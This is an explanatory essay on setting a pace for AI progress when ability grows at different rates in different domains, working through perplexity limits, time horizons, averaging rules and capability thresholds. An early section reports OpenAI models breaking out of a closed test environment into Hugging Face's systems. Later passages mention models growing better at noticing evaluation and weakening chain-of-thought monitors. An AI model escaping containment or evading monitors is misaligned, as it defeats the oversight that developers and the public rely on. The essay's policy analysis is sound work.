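# Uneven AI progress across domains and the problem of setting one pace

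## What a pacing rate is, and why uneven progress complicates it

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast AI systems gain ability, so that safety research, laws and defences can keep up. It need not mean a halt, since companies could keep training new models more slowly, or with waiting periods and outside checks between generations. AI systems gain ability at different speeds in different domains, which are areas of work, such as cyber operations, biology or office work, where ability can be measured separately. People who argue for pacing mostly talk about "the pace" of AI, in the singular, but a limit that suits biology may be far too loose for cyber operations and needlessly tight for office work.

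### How pacing became a practical question

Calls to slow AI down go back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks those calls made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous model might misbehave.

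By the summer of 2026 that objection had lost most of its force. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models, during an internal test of their hacking skills, had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the most capable current models. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,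 who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they want the ability to pause rather than a pause itself, and that no company thinks it can risk going first.

The letter's wording shows this difficulty. Its signatories worry about one domain, automated AI research, where systems that help build their successors could speed up everything else. Yet they say the world lacks the ability to pace progress "frontier-wide".

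In September Amodei went beyond asking for tools and called for a slower pace. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries (including limits on the rate of unchecked progress), and then coordination between governments worldwide. In November he followed with an outline for legislation and some small steps of his own. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and would try a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones.

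### The target rate

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, bases his case for restraint on the time that safety work takes. If there isn't enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage will be safe, he argues, the work fails, however clever it is and even if AI systems do most of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point about society at large. He said in a podcast interview, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

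One can turn this into arithmetic. Suppose that a body of rules or defences needs a year to adjust to each doubling of AI capability. Regulators have to write new tests, say, and hospitals and banks have to patch their software. Then the target rate, the growth in capability per year that a pacing scheme would allow, is one doubling a year. If the adjustment takes eighteen months, the target is two thirds of a doubling. More generally, let capability grow by *g* doublings a year and let institutions absorb *a* doublings a year. Then

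gap after *t* years = gap today + (*g* − *a*) × *t*

and pacing means bringing *g* down to *a*. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Setting *g* equal to *a* only stops the gap from growing. If institutions are already behind, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that in cyber security they may be, capability has to grow more slowly than *a* for a while, or somebody has to find a way to raise *a*. Faster patching and better-staffed regulators do the same work in the formula as slower training.

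This reasoning is a reconstruction, and the leading proposals do not yet include numbers. The July letter gives no rate. Amodei's November essay proposes that a government agency set capability thresholds. The agency could block a model that passed a threshold if its safeguards had not improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no specific values. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed a shared limit that month, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set an initial value or a date.

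AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by dates instead of rates, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being. With a single measure of capability, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. If a worrying level lies three doublings above today's models, a limit of one doubling a year puts it at least three years away. When several domains progress at different speeds, a date for one no longer fixes the date for the others. The paper also acknowledges that the "pace" of progress is an imperfect proxy for risk, which is its main concern.

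A single delay postpones progress without lowering its rate. Putting off one training run by six weeks moves every later date back by six weeks, and growth then resumes at its old speed. A wait that recurs with each generation, like Anthropic's 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, lowers the rate, at least to the extent that each model helps build the next.

### How to count a doubling

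All of this assumes that capability can double, but most test scores can't. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model that gets 60% on one can't double its score because the maximum is 100%.

The usual workaround is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do them. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates the difficulty of the tasks the system can manage. It does not mean that the system can do everything a person can do in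 two hours, or that it works unattended for that long. It is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and they are tidier than real work.

The doubling time is how long a measure of AI progress takes to double. Dividing twelve by the doubling time in months gives the number of doublings a year, so four months means three doublings, or eightfold growth. Published doubling times differ by domain and by method. Calculating one also requires a quantity without a ceiling, and it is less obvious what that quantity should be in biology or office work than in software.

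Even within one domain, a horizon is an average over uneven performance. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 1.5 to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### Uneven levels and uneven rates

AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. The phrase goes back to a 2023 field experiment on how AI affected consultants' productivity by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

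Uneven ability is more surprising within a single general-purpose model, because its abilities across many kinds of task rest on shared training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a simplified account of this training: a developer first trains one large model to predict text and other data, then uses further techniques to draw out abilities already latent in it. Cyber skills and spreadsheet skills therefore develop from the same initial training, but they can still reach very different levels.

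"Uneven" can mean two things that pacing needs to distinguish. A model may be better at one thing than at another, which is a difference in levels, or it may be improving faster at one than at the other, which is a difference in rates.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by nine researchers at Google DeepMind, provides figures that show both. The paper scores a model on each task by how many standard deviations its performance is above or below the human average. It applies this method to two generations of Google's Gemini model on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

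| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| Visual reasoning | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.49 |

On levels, mathematics is ahead in both generations. On rates, visual reasoning is ahead, with about five times the gain. Morris and colleagues also compute a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, and it falls from 1.50 to 0.91. By their measure Gemini became smoother, and it did so precisely because its abilities grew at different speeds. Anyone who watched only the index would see reassuring news, while anyone trying to set a speed limit would see two speeds. (The figures are a demonstration of the method, and the contrast owes something to the test. The competition has fifteen questions and the older model already averaged 13.2, which left little room to improve.)

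A single target rate can still work when domains differ only in their level of capability. Suppose a model has a time horizon of sixteen hours in cyber operations and one hour in office work, both horizons double once a year, and institutions can absorb one doubling a year in each. A target of one doubling a year then suits both domains, although the cyber skills will reach any given horizon four years before the office skills do, so the defenders of computer networks have to start work earlier. METR describes something close to this when it reports similar exponential trends in other domains, with different absolute horizons. If the trends were truly alike, most of the difficulty of setting one pace would go away, but a single target cannot suit domains that progress at different rates.

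### An example with three domains

This example uses simple, invented numbers. AI's cyber ability doubles three times a year, its biology ability once a year, and its ability at everyday office work once every two years. Institutions can absorb one doubling a year in each area, and they start out level with the technology.

| Domain | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Position of institutions after two years |
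|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 3 | 4 months | 8-fold | 4 doublings behind |
| Biology | 1 | 12 months | 2-fold | level |
| Office work | 0.5 | 24 months | 1.4-fold | 1 doubling in hand |

In this world, "the rate of AI progress" could reasonably mean the average of the three figures (1.5 doublings a year), the middle one (1), or the highest (3), and each leads to a different policy.

If a regulator goes by the average, which is 50% faster than institutions can handle, it slows everything by a third. Cyber ability still doubles twice a year, which is twice what defenders can absorb, while biology and office work slow down even though they posed no problem. (Weighting the domains by the number of people who work in them would probably bring the average below 1, because of office work.) If the regulator goes by the middle figure, AI is already on target and nothing changes, but after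 two years network defenders face systems sixteen times as capable as those they have prepared for. If the regulator goes by the highest figure, everything slows to a third of its speed. Defenders can then keep up with cyber ability, but biology takes three years to double and office work six, so people wait longer for any benefits in those domains.

No single multiplier is right for all three domains. Cyber ability would have to slow to a third of its current speed and biology would have to stay at its current speed, while office work could double its speed before it strained institutions.

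A delay measured in weeks runs into the same problem, though it looks fairer because it lasts equally long for everyone. Suppose the cyber gap has already opened and a six-week stop freezes all three abilities. Defenders use the time to absorb a little over a tenth of a doubling. When growth resumes at three doublings a year, the gap returns to its old size within about three weeks. In office work, where there was no pressure to relieve, the same stop holds back a seventeenth of a doubling.

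In the example, institutions move at the same speed in every domain, so only the technology causes trouble. In practice, patching software and preparing for an engineered disease are different jobs done by different people, and there is no reason to expect them to take equally long. Domains could therefore need different limits even if AI advanced at the same rate in all of them.

People who want to pace AI can respond in three ways. They can limit general capability using a single measure for the whole model, as Pachocki proposes to do with a score for how well it predicts text. They can set separate limits for each domain, so that cyber ability is capped while office skills continue to improve. This is close to the narrow agreements that Amodei would start with, according to The Indian Express, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Or they can hold every domain to a common pace,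 based on the most dangerous of the fast-moving domains, which in the example is cyber operations.

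## One limit on general capability

The simplest way to deal with uneven progress across domains is to limit the model as a whole. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most concrete proposal of this kind in the essay on perplexity that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He wants AI developers to agree on limits for one number, log-perplexity, which measures how far off a model is when it predicts text. Good text prediction is harmless in itself, but Pachocki thinks that the abilities people worry about, such as those in cyber operations, have come as by-products of it, and that the next ones will too.

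### What log-perplexity measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every point it gives a probability to each token that could come next. To score it, an evaluator takes text that the model did not train on, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*(token that came next)

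A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If Pachocki's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 on OpenAI's test text, and a model that scores 0.76 has a perplexity of about 2.1.

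Pachocki calls these models compressors because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. A program that predicts the next token well can store likely tokens in few bits and use longer codes for unlikely ones. GPT-3.5's score corresponds to about 1.4 bits per token, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 1.1.

### Why one number might be enough

The argument depends on Pachocki's two-stage picture of training. In this picture, pretraining creates abilities, and the second stage draws them out through prompting, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If new abilities originate in pretraining, a measure of pretraining captures something that all the domains have in common.

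Pachocki backs this up with OpenAI's own history.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, as in the original ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful reasoning in written steps ("chain of thought") |
| below 0.8 | recent models | transformative abilities in cyber security and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a recent model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
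| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Nobody knew in advance what would go in the right-hand column. Pachocki stresses this himself, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said of the graph that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. This unpredictability is the best argument for a single limit. A regulator who tests models for hacking and for help with biological weapons is testing where somebody already expects trouble, and will have no test for the next jump if it comes in another domain.

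The mathematics results show how abrupt a jump can be. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Extrapolating from earlier progress on those problems would have given little warning. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in deep learning research, perhaps as soon as 2027, with AI systems finding a run of improvements to pretraining that people had missed for years. He doubts that alignment and monitoring research would speed up enough to match.

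A measure of pretraining has practical attractions as well. Benchmarks wear out: it would make little sense to run GPT-2 on most of today's tests, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests of GPT-2's time. One can go on measuring prediction for much longer. The score is also available before a developer has turned the model into a product. And it doesn't depend on who does the research. Several proposals for watching AI research try to estimate how much of the work AI systems do, which is hard to define and easy to argue about. Log-perplexity falls by the same amount whether people or models had the good idea. (OpenAI's curve steepens sharply in 2026. Pachocki puts this down mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, though he reports that AI has already made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models.)

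He proposes a set of "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. As the scores fall towards 0.7, he expects such auditing to work less well and models to get better at noticing when they are being evaluated. A second limit, with its own milestone, would follow the first.

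The proposal is therefore a series of gates with no yearly rate. This is partly a strength, because setting a target rate requires an estimate of how many doublings institutions can absorb in a year, and nobody has a good one. With a gate, the wait lasts as long as the safety work takes. The weakness is that the gate opens when one particular kind of work is done. A better monitor would help a developer see what its model is doing, but it would not patch a hospital's software or help a health agency prepare for an engineered disease.

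### How other developers and researchers responded

According to Hindustan Times, Sam Altman called the disclosure the "most important thing" OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that in many possible pacing schemes, perplexity is a natural metric to track and base limits on. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

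Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures and calls pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is less satisfied with it as the basis for a limit and thinks a complete pacing scheme would have to make up for its drawbacks.

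The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, reached a similar verdict. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, though not as good as other pacing proposals, and they would accept perplexity limits as part of a larger scheme.

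### Progress that happens after pretraining

Pachocki himself raises the most serious objection. Letting a model reason in written steps greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. A limit on perplexity therefore doesn't cover any of the gains developers make in the second stage.

OpenAI's past models give some idea of how much that is. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold rise, or nearly six doublings in under two and a half years. (The figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes given earlier for GPT-5 comes from METR's older set of tasks. METR also revised recent values down by up to 20% in March 2026, which makes little difference here.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the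 step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains on the leading benchmarks of each period. Yet on Pachocki's graph, GPT-5.2, which came out after GPT-5, scores only slightly better than GPT-4.

If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's score, it would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 but would have allowed GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, and many people found it disappointing.

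The graph may understate the improvement since GPT-4. OpenAI has since switched to a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for the change. Larger tokens are harder to predict one at a time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, has also wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. But only a very large correction would make a nearly flat line match six doublings.

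Pachocki's account is consistent with the flat stretch. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, and seeing this led OpenAI to train for it. On this reading, pretraining had produced a lot of latent ability by 2023, and developers spent the next two and a half years bringing it out. That may well be right, but it doesn't help much with pacing. Network defenders have to deal with the ability that developers have brought out, and a limit on the amount of latent ability doesn't limit how fast developers bring it out.

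In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from late November 2026, Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models improve on a general capability index when the perplexity of their base models stays the same. Their scores rise 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, even a complete freeze on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In the three-domain example, if the freeze slowed every domain equally, cyber ability would still double about 1.6 times a year, while defenders can absorb only one doubling a year.

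Ivanov is not sure the figure carries over, particularly under a cap, which nobody has tried. The figure could rise because companies that can't improve pretraining would move money and researchers into the second stage, or it could fall if the stock of latent ability started to run out.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, also matters because it is where a developer can choose which domains to improve. Kaplan describes it as the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a company could leave the shared foundation unchanged and keep improving its model's cyber skills. The "other measurements" Pachocki mentions could include one that would detect this, but he does not specify any.

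### Training compute, an older single measure

Before perplexity, the obvious candidate for a single measure was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It is easier to verify than a prediction score because it depends on chips and electricity, and for years it followed capability closely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous one. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in pretraining to continue that trend, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

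Part of the reason was a shortage of chips, since a run of that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. The other part was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend, so compute still mattered. But a cap on pretraining compute set at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed a much more useful successor.

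A perplexity limit has one advantage over a compute limit, which is that it accounts for better training methods. If researchers find a method that produces a better predictor from the same chips, perplexity falls while compute stays the same. Neither measure includes what reinforcement learning adds to a finished base model, so either limit would have allowed GPT-5.

### Comparing one developer with another

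A common limit has to mean the same thing for every developer, but log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. The technical notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity.

Suppose two models do equally well on a passage, each with a total loss of 80. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 130, the first model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.62. The second model would wrongly appear to have leapt past the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit.

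Suleyman's suggestion to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text is a good answer to this objection, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Microsoft didn't need to do this because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models.

The choice of test text is harder to settle. According to PYMNTS, Suleyman cautioned that labs' scores are not directly comparable, and he described Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set as a special case. If every developer received the text, they could all train on it, which would make the scores meaningless. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run the models itself. Alternatively, each company could use its own text to report progress against its own earlier models. That would show whether the company was speeding up, but not whether it had reached a common limit.

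A company could also game a limit by deliberately making its model worse at predicting text. Larsen and colleagues observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly, since it would be wrong about every word with a "Z" in it, but it could be just as good at hacking. A company could look for less conspicuous handicaps. Larsen and colleagues add that perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

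The figures that OpenAI published measure how well models predict a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, rather than general text. Pachocki says he chose this test set because it gives the numbers the company relies on most. He concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. So for now, the proposed general measure covers only software, where AI is already strong. A developer that added a large library of biology papers to its training data might produce a model that knew much more biology but predicted OpenAI's code no better.

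The 52% estimate for open models came out much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous training data. This suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear, at least among models trained on broadly similar mixtures. The result doesn't show what would happen if a company changed its training mixture to stay under a limit.

### What a given score means

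Even if developers solved all of this and agreed on one test set and one way of counting, they would still have to choose a value for the limit and decide how much progress a fall of, say, 0.07 represents.

The score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Code and prose are partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of 0. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would eliminate 44% of the removable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same step would eliminate 15%. (Both floors are invented.) Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, the score will fall more slowly, but smaller drops will bring larger gains in ability. A rule that allowed the same fall in log-perplexity every year would then become looser every year. Gates tied to milestones avoid some of this problem, but somebody has to decide how far apart to put them.

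Researchers at Google DeepMind object, as PYMNTS reports, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gets nine right with 60% confidence in each answer has an average loss of 0.55, while one that gets eight right with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. The second model's lower loss gives it the better score, even though it got fewer answers right. This is a good reason not to rank models by small differences in score, but it is less of a problem for Pachocki's argument, which depends on large changes over several years.

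A more basic doubt is whether lower perplexity caused the new abilities. Between GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026, nearly everything improved, including training data, reinforcement learning and the amount of computing power that models could use on a single answer. Any quantity that moved steadily over those years would correlate with the arrival of mathematical ability. Pachocki's best evidence is the change of model itself, because OpenAI posed open problems both before and after the upgrade. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it is a single case, and the upgrade may have brought other changes. A proper test would give several base models of different quality the same second-stage training and compare what they could do. Pachocki's case would be much stronger if the better predictors did better in every domain, while improvement in only some domains would be an argument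 against using one number.

The unpredictability that supports Pachocki's case also makes it hard to choose a limit. If no one can predict which abilities will appear at 0.70, we can't know that it is the right place to stop. It might be far too late for cyber operations and much too early for everything else. Pachocki can answer that the limit is a precaution against the unknown, and that it is better to stop at an arbitrary point with working monitors than to go on without them. I think that answer is reasonable for a first limit but gets weaker with each additional one.

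### How an average hides a fast domain

Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so rapid progress in a small area barely changes it. Suppose 1% of a test set is code for breaking into computers, and a model's loss on that code falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while nothing else changes. The overall score drops by 0.004, which is one-twentieth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

An index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can have the same problem, depending on how it combines them. In the three-domain example, slowing everything until the mean rate falls from 1.5 doublings a year to 1 still leaves cyber ability doubling twice a year. Slow growth in office work offsets fast growth in hacking when the rates are averaged, but it doesn't help the people who defend networks.

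Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with the mirror image of this problem. Earlier work had scored GPT-5 at 58% of human-level general ability by averaging over ten areas of cognition, despite a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati wanted a rule under which strengths could not fully make up for such a gap, and used the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For growth rates *g*₁ to *g*ₙ in *n* domains it is

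*M*ₚ = ((*g*₁ᵖ + *g*₂ᵖ + … + *g*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Fourati lowers *p*, which gives more weight to the weakest area, and in the limit the weakest area alone decides the result. For pacing one would raise *p* instead, to give more weight to the fastest domain. (Fourati does not discuss pacing. Applying the formula to growth rates is an extension for illustration here.)

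With *p* = 2, the quadratic mean, the combined rate for the three domains is √((3² + 1² + 0.5²) / 3), or about 1.85. As *p* grows, the combined rate approaches 3, the rate in cyber operations. The table shows what happens under each rule when the regulator slows all three domains by the same proportion until the combined rate is one doubling a year.

| Rule | Combined rate today | Cyber after slowing | Biology after slowing | Office work after slowing | Cyber gap after two years |
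|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 doublings |
| Quadratic mean (*p* = 2) | 1.85 | 1.62 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.2 doublings |
| *p* = 4 | 2.29 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.6 doublings |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | none |

Each step down the table protects network defenders better but gives up more progress in biology and office work. There is no mathematical answer to which exponent to use. The exponent expresses how far a regulator will let slow progress in one domain offset fast progress in another, and that depends on how bad a cyber gap of one or two doublings would be. Only the maximum closes the gap entirely, because any rule that gives weight to the slower domains produces a result below 3.

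Another defect of the averages is that they depend on how one divides up the domains. If office work is split into accounting, drafting and scheduling, each doubling once every two years, the average of the five domains falls to 1.1 doublings a year, although no system has changed. The regulator then sees a technology that is only slightly too fast and slows it by 9%, which leaves cyber ability at 2.7 doublings a year. The quadratic mean also falls, from 1.85 to 1.47. A company that wanted a lenient limit would therefore have an incentive to propose more domains in which its models were improving slowly. The maximum stays at 3 however finely anyone divides office work, though dividing up cyber operations might well reveal a part that is improving faster.

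## Separate limits for separate domains

Every rule in that table slows all three domains by the same proportion, so a regulator has to decide how much progress in biology and office work to give up for safer computer networks. Separate limits avoid this trade. For each domain, the regulator estimates how fast AI is improving (*g*) and how fast the institutions concerned can adapt (*a*), and allows whichever is lower:

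allowed rate in a domain = min(*g*, *a*)

In the three-domain example, cyber ability would slow from three doublings a year to one. Biology would stay at one doubling a year and office work at half a doubling, because institutions in both domains are keeping up with AI. Over two years, AI's abilities would grow fourfold in cyber and biology and twofold in office work.

| Rule | Cyber operations | Biology | Office work |
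|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Slow everything until the average rate is 1 | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Slow everything until the fastest rate is 1 | 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Separate limits | 4-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |

In the last row, network defenders are as well off as in the row above, and people waiting for new medicines or better accounting software lose nothing. But the last row is realistic only if developers can hold back a model's cyber ability while its other abilities keep growing. This property is called separability, and general-purpose models may have little of it because their abilities depend on shared training.

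### Different dangers and different institutions

Separate limits can also allow for institutions that adapt at different speeds. If health agencies can absorb only half a doubling a year, biology needs a limit of 0.5, even though AI is improving only a third as fast in biology as in cyber operations. If automated patching lets network defenders absorb two doublings a year, the cyber limit can rise to 2. A single limit for both domains would be too high for the health agencies or lower than the network defenders can handle.

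Falling behind is also worse in some domains than in others. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far larger. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, share this concern. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Defenders might not be able to produce and distribute good protective equipment in time to stop an attack. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, so a gap of one doubling may be tolerable in cyber security for a few months, but in biology a cautious regulator would want institutions to be ahead from the start.

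Amodei thinks governments should regulate AI itself more tightly, but in the sciences that AI speeds up, he is more worried that regulators will hold back progress. Medicine is his main example. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European approval process, which is built on the assumption that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produces many more candidates, and better ones, that process will become backlogged.

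He wants the agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI methods in place of slower steps. For instance, a model that predicts toxicity could replace some animal tests, and simulated control groups could reduce the number of patients a trial has to recruit. He also wants more flexible routes to early approval for treatments that work unexpectedly well.

In the formula, faster drug approvals raise *a* for medicine, and Amodei adds that they may also help with biodefence. So the same reform could bring benefits sooner and make a higher limit on biological ability safe. It wouldn't justify raising a general limit on capability, because approving drugs faster doesn't make it any safer for models to get better at hacking.

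### The thresholds developers already use

The largest AI companies already organize their safety policies by domain. Each names a few dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level, called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the levels in each category to two, High and Critical (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A model is at High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release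 the model.

The difference matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model called Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. Less than two weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

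By November OpenAI had added checks that apply in every domain. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same basic design. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises it as adding safeguards when models reach specified capability and risk thresholds. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones, and it treats automated AI research separately. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyber attacks and machine-learning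 research, and since September 2025 also for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google is supposed to protect the model better against theft and restrict what users can get from it.

None of these policies limits office skills, translation or mathematics, so in principle slow and harmless domains aren't held back because of the dangerous ones. But although the policies measure capabilities by domain, their restrictions mostly apply to the whole model. In practice, a company that holds back a model because of its hacking skills also holds back its spreadsheet skills.

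### Why a threshold does not set a speed

Capability thresholds are gates, like Pachocki's limits on perplexity, and between gates developers can go as fast as they like.

How much a gate slows progress depends on the distance between gates and the length of the wait. Let the next gate be *d* doublings away, let ability grow at *g* doublings a year between gates, and let the developer wait *w* years at each gate. Then

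average rate = *d* / (*d*/*g* + *w*)

If cyber ability doubles three times a year and the gates are three doublings apart, the model reaches the next gate after a year. If the developer then needs three months to finish its safeguards, the average rate falls to 3/1.25, or 2.4 doublings a year. If the safeguards are ready by then, there is no wait and the rate stays at 3. The wait would have to last two years to bring the average down to the one doubling a year that defenders can absorb.

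Existing policies make a developer wait until its own safeguards are in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its files from theft. Like Pachocki's gates, these policies can let the developer proceed before anyone outside the company has adapted. The safeguards also don't help much if a less careful company reaches the same level of capability a few months later.

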